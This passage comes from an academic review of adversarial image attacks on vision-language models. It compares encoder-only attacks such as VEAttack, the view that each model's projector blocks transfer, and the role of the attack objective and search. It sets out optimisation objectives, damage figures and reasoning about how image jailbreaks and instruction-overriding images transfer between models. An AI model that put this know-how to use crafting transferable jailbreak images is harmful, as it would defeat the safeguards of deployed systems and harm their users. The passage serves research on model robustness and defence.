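Mei and colleagues make a more specific case for the encoder with VEAttack, which first appeared in 2025. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they justify targeting the encoder by its "centrality and widespread reuse" in VLMs. In their conference slides, they add that an attack on one basic component is less likely to overfit to a particular task.

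VEAttack is untargeted and looks for the permitted change that makes the patch tokens of the altered image point as far away as possible from those of the clean image:

$$
\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),
$$

where $f$ now returns only the patch tokens.

Mei and colleagues tested it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo-9B, which is from another family. All three VLMs use CLIP ViT-L/14 as their encoder. The table gives average scores at a budget of 4/255. CIDEr measures how closely the model's captions agree with captions written by people, and POPE tests whether the model can tell if particular objects are in the picture.

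| Benchmark | Task | Clean score | Score after attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Captioning | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k | Captioning | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA | Questions about text in pictures | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 | General questions | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE | Presence of objects | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

The abstract's 75.7% figure for question answering comes from TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture. The loss on VQAv2 was much smaller. Mei and colleagues suspect that models rely less on the image when answering questions than when captioning. In their measurements, average attention from output tokens to image tokens was 0.10 in captioning and 0.08 in question answering, while attention to the user's instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.47. A model can also guess many answers from the question alone, which no attack on the image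 can prevent.

### Two propositions about the features

Mei and colleagues support the method with two mathematical results. Proposition 1 is the bound given earlier for the step from the encoder to the language model. A linear projector $W$ scales any feature change by at least its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$. The bound is useful only if this value is above zero, which is possible in LLaVA because the projector widens each vector. A linear projector that narrowed the vectors would erase some changes completely. Mei and colleagues measured a value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear projector with that value would turn a feature shift of size 10 into a change of at least about 6 in the language model's input.

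The projector of LLaVA-1.5 has two layers, however, so a singular value of one matrix gives no bound for the whole projector. For a small shift in one patch token, the corresponding quantity is the smallest singular value of the projector's Jacobian $J_M$ at that token. This value varies from token to token and can be far below 0.597, because GELU is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. It guarantees nothing for a large shift. Direct measurement gives better evidence that the shift survives. When Mei and colleagues raised the perturbation budget, the encoder's features and the projector's output both changed more.

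Proposition 2 gives the limit of about $3/\sqrt{n}$, mentioned earlier, on how far an attack on the class token shifts the patch tokens. The proof traces a change of size 1 in the class token back through one attention layer to the layer's inputs, then forward to the patch tokens. It assumes that every token attends almost equally to all others, so each attention weight is about $1/n$ for $n$ patches, and that the norm $\sigma_V$ of the layer's value matrix is close to 1.

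On the way back, the class token's own input changes by about 1, because the layer adds each token's input directly to its output. Each patch input changes by only about $1/n$. On the way forward, three contributions reach each patch token:

- about $1/n$ from the class token's input, which changed by 1 and has an attention weight of $1/n$;
- about $1/n$ from all the patch inputs together, since there are $n$ of them, each with a change of $1/n$ and a weight of $1/n$;
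- about $1/n$ from the change in the patch's own input.

Each patch token therefore shifts by at most about $3/n$. Combining $n$ such shifts multiplies the size by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives

$$
\frac{\lVert\Delta z_{\text{patch}}\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta z_{\text{class}}\rVert_2}
\;\lesssim\; \sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{3}{n} \;=\; \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}},
\qquad
n=256:\;\; \frac{3}{16}\approx 0.19 .
$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The 3 in the numerator comes from setting $\sigma_V$ to 1 in $2\sigma_V+\sigma_V^2$. Mei and colleagues measured a $\sigma_V$ of 1.23 in the encoder's last layer. With that value, the numerator is almost 4 and the ratio for 256 patches is about a quarter, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

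Other steps in the proof are less secure. It analyzes only one layer and assumes that the change keeps its size through all the earlier ones. It also assumes that attention is spread evenly, which is not true of real encoders. To get from the patch tokens to the language model's input, the proof divides one attack's lower bound by the other's. The actual changes can exceed these bounds by large and different amounts, so their ratio need not obey the same limit.

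Experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B support the choice of patch tokens more directly. At 4/255, attacking only the class token cut the COCO captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking only the patch tokens cut it to 7.1. Attacking both cut it to 10.5, so including the class token made the attack slightly weaker. Still, the class-token attack removed more than three quarters of the score, much more than one might expect from a ratio of 3/16.

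### Cost and transfer between tasks

VEAttack takes much less computation than an end-to-end attack, though the reported eightfold saving comes from a comparison that favours it. Mei and colleagues report that VEAttack took 5.3 hours on the full COCO captioning set, compared with an estimated 41.9 hours for an end-to-end attack by Schlarmann and Hein. For this test, they halved VEAttack's usual number of steps and raised its perturbation limit to 8/255. With the usual number of steps and a limit of 4/255, it took 8.5 hours, about a fifth of the end-to-end time.

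The slower attack did more damage to the model it was made on. It cut LLaVA-1.5's captioning score to 3.1 and its TextVQA accuracy to zero, while VEAttack at 4/255 cut them to 7.1 and 10.1. This would be expected if the gradient through the language model helps on the surrogate. The argument for attacking the encoder is therefore that it is faster and transfers more widely.

Mei and colleagues also tried adding a loss on the language model's hidden states to VEAttack's loss on the encoder's features. This nearly quadrupled the running time but changed the captioning scores by at most 1.5 points, raising them in some tests and lowering them in others. The scores were already so close to zero that there was little room to lower them further, so the language model's gradient might still be useful for a harder goal.

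The test of end-to-end images across tasks mentioned earlier also included OK-VQA, a second question-answering benchmark. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores after each attack.

| Images optimised for | COCO captioning | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captioning, end-to-end | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2, end-to-end | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA, end-to-end | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
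| No particular task (VEAttack) | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

Each end-to-end attack was much weaker on tasks other than its own, and VEAttack did more damage in all six of those cases. But Mei and colleagues understate the end-to-end attacks' damage to other tasks when they call it "not obvious". Images made for captioning cut the VQAv2 score by 28.6 points, about four fifths of the loss VEAttack caused, and came even closer to VEAttack's effect on OK-VQA. Images made for VQAv2 halved the captioning score.

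The images made to attack captioning also did more harm on each set of questions than images made for the other set. A caption covers the whole picture, whereas an answer may depend on a single detail, so the broader objective may explain part of the difference. All these attacks except VEAttack used gradients through the same language model, so including that model cannot explain why some of those attacks transferred better than others.

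In three sample captions that Mei and colleagues show, the end-to-end attack made the captions wrong but left some of the original content, such as "in the water" or "running". After VEAttack, the captions described unrelated things, such as food or a game controller. An attack that aims to make one caption unlikely can succeed by changing a few of its words, which leaves other information about the picture available for other tasks.

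These experiments keep the model fixed and change the task. They support the claim that end-to-end images overfit to a task, but they can't show whether the images also overfit to one language model.

### When changed features are not enough

A larger shift in the features does not always do more harm to the answer. Proposition 1 bounds the Euclidean size of the shift, but when Mei and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity as the loss, the attack became much weaker. At 4/255, it left a COCO captioning score of 39.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.1 for the cosine loss. Unless the search failed to find large shifts with the Euclidean loss, the direction of the shift must matter more than its size.

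Mei and colleagues explain that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few dimensions to which the projector hardly responds, while a cosine similarity loss changes the overall meaning of the features. This reasonably explains their choice of loss, but it also implies that the projector affects which changes reach the language model. The language model affects the outcome too. Zhang and colleagues found that the patches that matter most to an encoder need not be the ones the language model uses for its answer.

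Zini and colleagues' experiments show that disrupting an image's features is easier than controlling a model's answer. They attacked the encoders of four VLMs, using 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, and had another language model judge the resulting descriptions. Untargeted attacks, which pushed the features away from those of the original picture, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. When the attacks instead pulled the features towards those of a second, randomly chosen picture, success ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision, even though the smallest perturbation budget they tried was about 13/255.

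The untargeted attacks changed Phi-3.5-Vision's description in 93% to 97% of cases, so its encoder was easy to disrupt. The targeted attacks may have failed because the search could not get the features close enough to the target, or because close features still produced a different description. The success rates do not show which explanation is right. Either way, a strong untargeted result on an encoder is weak evidence that an attacker could use it to plant a chosen description, let alone an instruction.

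Most of this evidence also comes from victims that contain the attacked encoder. Zini and colleagues tested each image only on the VLM whose encoder they had used to make it, so they did not test their claim about other systems with the same encoder. Mei and colleagues used three main victims with different language models. At 4/255, the COCO score fell to 7.1 and 6.5 on the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and to 3.7 on OpenFlamingo. These results are good evidence that damage to shared features transfers across language models, but they provide little evidence about transfer between encoders, which an attacker needs when the victim's encoder is unknown or private.

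The image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same vision encoder. A defender of the encoder view can reconcile this with VEAttack's results by arguing that the jailbreak images were fitted to how one language model uses the features, whereas VEAttack damages the features so badly that no language model can recover the picture. But the attacks differ in their goals as well as their surrogates. Spoiling a description only requires the loss of information, while a jailbreak requires the features to have a specific effect on the language model. Untargeted encoder attacks therefore cannot show that an encoder would have been the better surrogate for a jailbreak.

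Mei and colleagues answer the objection about shared encoders by reporting damage to some VLMs with other encoders, especially from images made on versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks. However, they also report that images made on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL had almost no effect on other models. They suggest that further training has specialised the features of large VLMs' encoders. In support, they plotted patch tokens from the mPLUG-Owl2, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 encoders, and the tokens formed three separate clusters.

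The plot is weak evidence for this explanation, because features from separately trained networks can form separate clusters even when the networks respond to pictures in similar ways. But if the explanation is right, the argument from reuse applies to fewer cases. Two VLMs may start from the same public encoder, but if their developers train it further in different ways, an attacker can no longer download the exact network that either uses.

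## The view that each model's projector blocks the transfer

The encoder view does not easily explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the projector blocks the transfer. Each VLM learns its own projector, so the same picture reaches each language model as a different set of vectors, and there is no reason to expect an image tuned to one set to work on another.

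Their claim also covers models other than VLMs. They argue that an attack on an input that models share, such as the pixels given to image classifiers, can transfer, but an attack on a model's internal representations transfers only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. This means roughly that the same input produces vectors pointing the same way in both models.

On this view, images belong in the second group even though different models can take the same picture as input, because the language model receives the projector's output, not the pixels. Word vectors come from a fixed table, so a text attack can only choose entries from it. Image vectors vary continuously and usually match no word. A change to the picture therefore affects the language model much as a direct change to its activations would, and it passes through a projector that no other model has.

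*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper listed at ICLR 2026, makes the claim more strongly than the 2025 version, which called alignment one sufficient condition and allowed that there might be others. The later version calls alignment "the deciding mechanism" and describes image perturbations as becoming orthogonal vectors in different models.

### Two networks that compute the same function

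Gupta and colleagues support the claim with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\varphi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, then into a single score:

$$
f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x),
$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. The score can stand for how strongly the network leans towards a harmful answer. Now write the same network in different internal coordinates. For any invertible matrix $Q$, let the second network have

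$$
\tilde\varphi(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w .
$$

The two changes cancel out:

$$
\tilde f(x) = \tilde w\cdot\tilde\varphi(x) = w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\varphi(x) = f(x).
$$

Both networks give the same score for every input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $r$ directly to the internal representation. The score of the first network rises by $w\cdot r$. If the attacker adds the same $r$ inside the second network, its score rises by $\tilde w\cdot r = w\cdot Qr$. The harm is equal only if

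$$
w\cdot(Qr - r) = 0,
$$

that is, if $Q$ moves $r$ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. This holds when $Q$ changes nothing, but for most matrices it fails.

To find out how much harm survives, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation (reflections count too). The attacker uses the most harmful $r$ of a given length, which points along $w$. With $\theta = w/\lVert w\rVert$, the ratio of the harm on the second network to the harm on the first is

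$$
R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \theta\cdot Q\theta .
$$

A random rotation sends $\theta$ to a random direction, so $R$ is the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. In a space with many dimensions, two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The squares of the $H$ coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/H$, and this is the variance of $R$. Gupta and colleagues also derive the average size of $R$ and a limit on how often it is large:

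$$
\mathbb{E}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},\qquad \Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.
$$

For $H = 4096$, the width of the vectors that enter Vicuna-7B, the average absolute ratio is $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)} \approx 0.012$. The effect on the second network is typically about 1% as large as the effect on the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign and makes the harmful answer less likely. The chance that $|R|$ reaches 0.1 is at most $2e^{-20.5}$, or less than 3 in a billion. The length of $r$ doesn't affect the ratio because it cancels out.

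### Classifiers and soft prompts

The same contrast appeared in ten image classifiers that all used the ResNet18 architecture. Gupta and colleagues optimised perturbations that were each meant to work on many pictures. Perturbations optimised on the pixels did about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made on, or slightly worse. Perturbations optimised at any inner layer tested had almost no effect when inserted at the same layer of another classifier.

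For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, 80 in this case, that the attacker places in front of the vectors of the user's request. Gradient descent chooses the vectors, which need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt therefore resembles the projector's output for an adversarial image, except that no image has to produce it. The team optimised soft prompts to make models comply with harmful requests and tried them on eight language models, in three groups whose members have vectors of the same width. Almost none worked on a model other than the one they were optimised on. The optimisation was unstable, and success on the source model varied widely between random starts, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions.

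They then made a set of models whose representations should be aligned. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, often without becoming less successful.

The team compared the models' representations of 100 text passages using two measures. The first is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that two models produce for the same passage. The second is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges the passages relative to one another. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the two models' representations, the formula they give is

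$$
\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}},\qquad K=AA^{\top},\; L=BB^{\top}.
$$

| Pair of language models | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistent |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | very rare |

Rotating a network's features doesn't change CKA, because replacing $A$ with $AQ$ gives $AQQ^{\top}A^{\top} = AA^{\top}$, which leaves $K$ the same. Two networks related as in the derivation would have a CKA of 1 and, for a random rotation, a cosine near 0. Some of the independent pairs fit this pattern, but those with a CKA near 0.4 differ by more than a rotation.

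Soft prompts can transfer between the fine-tuned models, but this result doesn't show why. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, two models still behave almost identically and have very similar weights, so almost any theory of transfer would predict success between them, including theories that don't involve geometry.

### Similarity before and after the projector

To apply the idea to VLMs, Gupta and colleagues compared representations of the same images in the encoder's patch features, the projector's output and the last layer of the language model. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar representations. By the last layer, VLMs with the same underlying language model had highly similar representations again. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projectors make the representations diverge and that the language models then make them converge.

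If models diverge at the projector, that would explain why sharing an encoder did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks transfer. It also fits the failed transfer between their one-stage and two-stage models, which initially differed mainly in the projector.

The measurements are weak evidence for such a specific conclusion. Gupta and colleagues used 100 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Such pictures test little of what a VLM can recognize. Gupta and colleagues also describe their two similarity measures as heuristic and do not claim that either is enough to predict transfer.

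CKA is particularly hard to interpret with so few images. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, which makes $K$ and $L$ both close to multiples of the identity matrix even if the two models have nothing in common. With 100 images and 4,096 independent random numbers for each, two unrelated sets of representations would score about $4096/(4096+99)\approx 0.98$. Real representations vary in fewer independent directions, so this effect should inflate their score less. Still, the high CKA that some groups of VLMs had after the projector doesn't establish that their projectors agree up to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses a corrected version of CKA for which unrelated representations score zero on average.

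The high similarity at the last layer could arise even if the VLMs treat the images differently. Activations usually contain a large component that is the same for every input, and two VLMs built on the same language model could share it. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, subtract this component before comparing vectors, because otherwise it dominates the cosine. The formulas that Gupta and colleagues give for the two measures don't include this subtraction. The low cosine after the projector is harder to explain away, and it matters more for their argument.

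Even if both results are right, they are about ordinary pictures. If the language models' representations of an ordinary picture become similar again by the last layer, the language models are compensating for the difference between projectors on such pictures. That difference could explain the failed jailbreaks only if the compensation broke down for adversarial images. Measuring how far one adversarial image shifts the activations of two VLMs, and in which directions, would test this, but similarity between their responses to clean pictures does not.

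### Attacks that start after the projector

The most direct evidence that the projector blocks transfer comes from an attack that bypasses it. Gupta and colleagues optimised a perturbation to the vectors that the projector produces for an image, using only the language model that follows. They otherwise kept the method of Schaeffer and colleagues. These perturbations jailbroke other VLMs when inserted at the same point. Because the attack transferred when it bypassed the encoder and projector but not when it went through them, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

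A perturbation inserted there may be one that no picture can produce. LLaVA-1.5 takes in 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, or about 339,000 numbers. Its projector puts out 576 × 4,096, or about 2.36 million. The outputs that images can produce therefore form a set with at most about a seventh as many dimensions as the full space. For a single patch, the projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so three quarters of the directions around any output are out of reach. An attacker who can use all of them has a much easier task than one who has to find a picture. The perturbations that transfer might be the ones no picture can cause, and the experiment would then be weak evidence about why pictures fail to transfer.

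This result also seems to conflict with the soft-prompt findings. Both attacks insert optimised vectors into a language model's input, but soft prompts failed to transfer between independently developed language models, while the post-projector perturbations succeeded. The VLMs in the post-projector experiment probably had the same or closely related language models, which respond to a given vector in similar ways. If so, the experiment shows that the projector matters when the language models are already this similar. An unknown commercial model would also have a different language model, so removing the projector would not solve the problem that stopped the soft prompts from transferring.

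The perturbations transferred at the very layer where no two VLMs had similar representations. This is possible because the similarity scores measure where each projector maps an image, while the attack depends on how each language model responds to a given vector. Two language models can respond alike to the same vector even if their projectors map an image to quite different ones, so low similarity between projector outputs doesn't by itself show that an attack will fail.

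### Whether real models differ by a rotation

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. Murphy and Brostow tested how well a rotation describes the difference between language models. For each word, they computed the direction at an inner layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. These directions correspond to $w$ in the derivation and change the same way when the coordinates change.

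For pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation from one model to the other using 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they added the first model's rotated direction to the second model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those produced by the second model's own direction for the word. The correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in the late layers. The best linear map of any kind reached 0.85 and 0.78. Rotations fitted after shuffling the word pairs gave no positive correlation.

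A rotation doesn't account for the whole difference between the models, but it captures most of what a linear map can. This may be partly because the models rescale each activation vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. A change of coordinates can leave a model's function intact only if it preserves those lengths, which restricts it to rotations, apart from an overall scale. Rotations are therefore a natural choice of $Q$ for rewriting a single model. As Murphy and Brostow point out, this argument doesn't show that two separately trained models must be related by a rotation. They rely on their measurements for that.

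These findings support part of the projector view. As the derivation suggests, a direction taken from one model has to be converted to the other's coordinates before it has the right effect. But a rotation learned from some words also works for words it was not fitted on, so the models arrange concepts in largely the same way even though their coordinates differ. When two models process an input through their own layers, each uses its own coordinates, and the shared arrangement may be enough for the input to affect both.

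Murphy and Brostow also took directions from language models and added them to the visual patch tokens of Qwen3-VL, before the part that corresponds to a projector. On photographs of one object, this made the model report a different, chosen object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own directions. Some feature shifts evidently keep their meaning through a projector. This isn't blind transfer, because they needed Qwen3-VL's weights to fit the rotation, and they added the shift directly instead of producing it with an image.

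They found no detectable similarity between the arrangement of patch activations in Qwen3-VL's encoder and that of language-model activations. The correlation was 0.07, and chance alone can give 0.12. But the directions to which the models respond had a correlation of 0.33. Comparing activations can therefore miss an agreement in how two models react to a change, and Gupta and colleagues compared only activations in their post-projector measurements.

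### An image is still shared input

The most serious problem for the projector view is that the two networks in its derivation give the same score for every input, so an adversarial image made on one would work equally well on the other, no matter how $Q$ rotates the representation. The 1% ratio applies to a vector inserted by hand into both networks, whereas each victim processes an image through its own encoder and projector.

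Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers could defend a model by randomly permuting its weights. A permutation that leaves the model's answers unchanged would stop soft prompts made on the original, but every adversarial image would still work because the altered model would respond to every picture as the original does. The later version's suggestion that misaligned internal interfaces are a "natural defense" needs the same qualification.

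The chain rule shows what the view needs in addition. Suppose that surrogate and victim have the same encoder, and that an attack shifts its features by a small amount $\Delta z$. Let $g = J_M^{\top}\nabla_m\ell$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, which combines a model's projector and its language model. With $S$ for the surrogate and $V$ for the victim,

$$
\Delta\ell^{S}\approx g^{S}\cdot\Delta z,\qquad \Delta\ell^{V}\approx g^{V}\cdot\Delta z .
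$$

An end-to-end attack looks for a $\Delta z$ that lies along $g^S$, as far as the pixels allow. Whether it harms the victim depends on the angle between $g^S$ and $g^V$. Different projectors need not produce a large angle. If the victim's projector is $Q^{-1}$ times the surrogate's, and its language model has adapted so that $\nabla_m\ell$ becomes $Q^{\top}$ times what it was, the two gradients are identical:

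$$
g^{V}=\big(Q^{-1}J_M\big)^{\top}Q^{\top}\nabla_m\ell = J_M^{\top}\nabla_m\ell = g^{S}.
$$

Transfer fails only if the victim's language model does not undo the difference between the projectors for this particular shift. Training favors undoing it for some shifts. For example, both VLMs must tell a dog from an elephant, so both should react to the feature changes that separate the two. But training does not determine how either VLM reacts to changes that ordinary pictures never cause, so for those changes $g^S$ and $g^V$ could be nearly as unrelated as in the random-rotation model.

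This gives a narrower version of the projector view, in which projectors and language models together block the shifts that have no shared meaning and let the others through. It would explain why encoder-only attacks do transfer. The VT-Attack images that Zhang and colleagues tested still had some success on models that differed from LLaVA-1.5 in all three parts. Huang, Erfani and colleagues report in *X-Transfer Attacks* that a single perturbation can fool various CLIP encoders and the VLMs built on them. If every projector turned a feature shift into something unrelated, these attacks should also have failed. The coherent but unrelated captions that followed VEAttack also suggest that the shifted features still carried a meaning the language model could use, though the wrong one.

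Gradients through a projector can also produce images that other models recognise. Wybitul and colleagues started from a grey image and optimised it through the encoder, projector and early layers of Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, to make the image's representation resemble the model's representation of a word, such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5 what the picture showed and told it the category, for example "animal". For images made at the first layer of the language model, GPT-5 gave the intended answer for more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, but almost never for famous people or nationalities. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals.

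So a search through one model's projector can find content that another model recognises. But Wybitul and colleagues did not restrict themselves to a small perturbation budget, as is usual for adversarial images. They built the picture from coarse and fine layers, with random shifts and noise, to avoid patterns that exploit one model. Some of the resulting pictures had the word written in them. GPT-5 may have recognised the pictures for the same reasons a person would. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shifts towards shared visual concepts can transfer between models with different projectors, but it does not show whether barely visible perturbations can produce such shifts through a whole VLM.

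On this account, a jailbreak is a hard case because it has no obvious picture to imitate. With little shared meaning to target, the search may have to rely on directions peculiar to the surrogate. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare their work with studies that did find transfer. Those studies used recognisable content, aimed at toxic text in general, or attacked one request at a time. Gupta and colleagues sought a universal image that overrides the model's instructions, and they concede that this goal may make their images unusually brittle. They do not know which of these differences determines whether an image transfers.

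Two results from 2026 make it even harder to separate the effect of shared inputs from that of internal representations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) also attributes the transfer of text jailbreaks to similar representations, and reports that requests framed through a persona transfer far more often than requests in cipher. Sharing text as an input therefore does not fully explain why text jailbreaks transfer. The UltraBreak image of Cui and colleagues transferred to several victim models that had their own projectors. Cui and colleagues credit their objective and their limits on the image's patterns, neither of which aligns the projectors.

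An attacker could instead train the surrogate's encoder and projector until their outputs resemble the victim's, as *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) proposes for a victim that the attacker can only query. Better transfer after this training would fit the projector view, but it would fit the encoder view equally well, because the method trains both parts at once.

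## The view that the objective and the search matter more than the surrogate

The encoder and projector views are both explanations of why a whole VLM makes a worse surrogate than an encoder. But the attacks in the studies behind that comparison also had different goals. An encoder-only attack usually has to make the victim misread a picture. Most of the end-to-end images that failed to transfer had to make the victim produce particular text, such as one fixed sentence in the hijacks of Bailey and colleagues, or a useful answer to a harmful request in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues. If the second goal is harder to transfer between models, the choice of surrogate may explain little of the difference.

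### Two variables that change together

Separating the effect of the surrogate from the effect of the task requires results for the two rarer pairings. One uses a whole VLM to make the victim misread an image, and the other uses an encoder to make the victim write text it would otherwise refuse to write.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) comes close to the first pairing. It tests VLMs as reviewers of scientific papers and alters the figures to raise the review score. Figures optimised with PGD through one VLM of about 7 billion parameters raised scores from other VLMs of that size by 9.8 to 12.5 points on average. On models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the rise was 7.4 to 8.9 points. The paper concludes that the altered figures exploit visual features that the models share. This task resembles a misreading more than a jailbreak, because a review score is a judgement about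 the figure. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that untargeted images made through LLaVA can transfer too, though mainly between models with related encoders.

For the second pairing, *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that plain CLIP feature matching also does poorly at getting models to produce text they would normally refuse to write.

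In these examples, success varies more with the task than with the surrogate. But they come from separate studies with different victims and measures, so they can't show how much of the usual contrast the task explains. There is also a counterexample in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025), which optimised images through whole VLMs to make the models reply with a fixed phrase. It reports that images optimised on several VLMs at once also worked on architectures outside that group.

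Whether such an image works depends on how success is defined. *VisInject* (2026) builds on the attack of Rahmatullaev and colleagues. It optimises images through two to four VLMs and evaluates separately whether they disrupt the answer and whether they inject the attacker's content. An image that only disrupts the answer would count as a success in most encoder-only studies but as a failure in most jailbreak studies.

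### Why a shift can disrupt without dictating

An invented example in two dimensions, not taken from any study, shows how one feature shift can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that the surrogate becomes more likely to give the wanted reply as its features move in the direction $w$. The attacker finds an image that shifts them by $r$, which points exactly that way. The victim's projector turns every shift by 90 degrees, which the matrix $Q$ represents, while its language model still responds to $w$:

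$$
w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad
r=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad
Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
Qr=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The shift has length 2 in both models, but its component along $w$ is $w\cdot r=2$ in the surrogate and $w\cdot Qr=0$ in the victim. Because the victim's features have still moved, its description of the picture may be wrong, but the shift does not make the wanted reply more likely. After a turn of 60 degrees, half the effect would remain. After a turn of 180 degrees, the image would make the reply less likely.

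A shift's length is only a rough measure of the disruption it causes, because real projectors stretch some shifts and shrink others. Mei and colleagues' attack also did less damage when its loss rewarded sheer distance.

The example also assumes that the victim's language model has not adapted to its own projector. According to the narrower projector view, training makes this adaptation likely for shifts with a shared meaning, such as from "dog" to "cat", but not for shifts in an arbitrary direction.

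Image classifiers provide some evidence for this qualification. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that targeted pixel perturbations, which had to make a classifier label pictures of one class as a particular other class, transferred between ten classifiers. This was an easy case, because the classifiers differed only in their random seeds and the smallest limit on the change was 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range if values run from 0 to 1. Still, targeting a specific result did not prevent transfer when that result was a category every model had learned.

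Dividing attacks only into untargeted and targeted is therefore too coarse. It also matters whether the target is something a picture can show, such as an object, or something it can't, such as a jailbreak.

### How much freedom an image gives the search

The search itself may also be to blame for the failures. To illustrate their conjecture that an image gives the optimiser too many degrees of freedom, Schaeffer and colleagues compare image attacks with GCG, a well-known text attack that appends a string of tokens to a request. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of at most 160,000, the number of possible strings is at most $160{,}000^{20}$. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each. The two totals are

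$$
160{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{104},
\qquad
256^{\,512\times512\times3}=256^{\,786{,}432}\approx 10^{1{,}893{,}917}.
$$

Schaeffer and colleagues round these to $10^{100}$ and $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. The attacker chooses about 346 bits in the first case and 6.3 million in the second.

This much freedom would explain why breaking eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as breaking one. To a first approximation, each model's loss falls when the image moves in one direction. In a space of 786,432 dimensions, eight unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so the optimiser can add a separate step for each model with little interference between them. Schaeffer and colleagues set no perturbation budget, so the optimiser could take all eight steps in full. The resulting image would barely lower the loss of a ninth model, whose own direction is nearly perpendicular to the other eight.

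Even if each request needs its own direction in each model, the optimiser has far more directions than it needs. The attacks on the ensembles used AdvBench, which has about 500 requests, so eight models would require about 4,000 directions, or roughly half a percent of those available. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore doubt that larger ensembles alone would constrain the search enough, and suggest that constraints, regularisation or a different optimiser may be necessary.

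But a count of possible images doesn't show that the search has overfitted. Adversarial images for classifiers come from equally large spaces, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves cite the transfer of those images as an established finding. The space is still very large under a perturbation budget. At 8/255, a colour value can usually take 17 levels, which leaves about $10^{967{,}664}$ versions of a 512 × 512 image, yet encoder-only attacks with that budget transfer to some victim models.

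The optimiser does not pick at random from all these images either. What counts is where it ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, describe transfer in this way for text. Let $F_V$ be the set of inputs that jailbreak the victim, and let $F_S^{s}$ be the set of successful attacks that the search can reach on the surrogate. The attack transfers reliably if nearly everything in the second set also belongs to the first:

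$$
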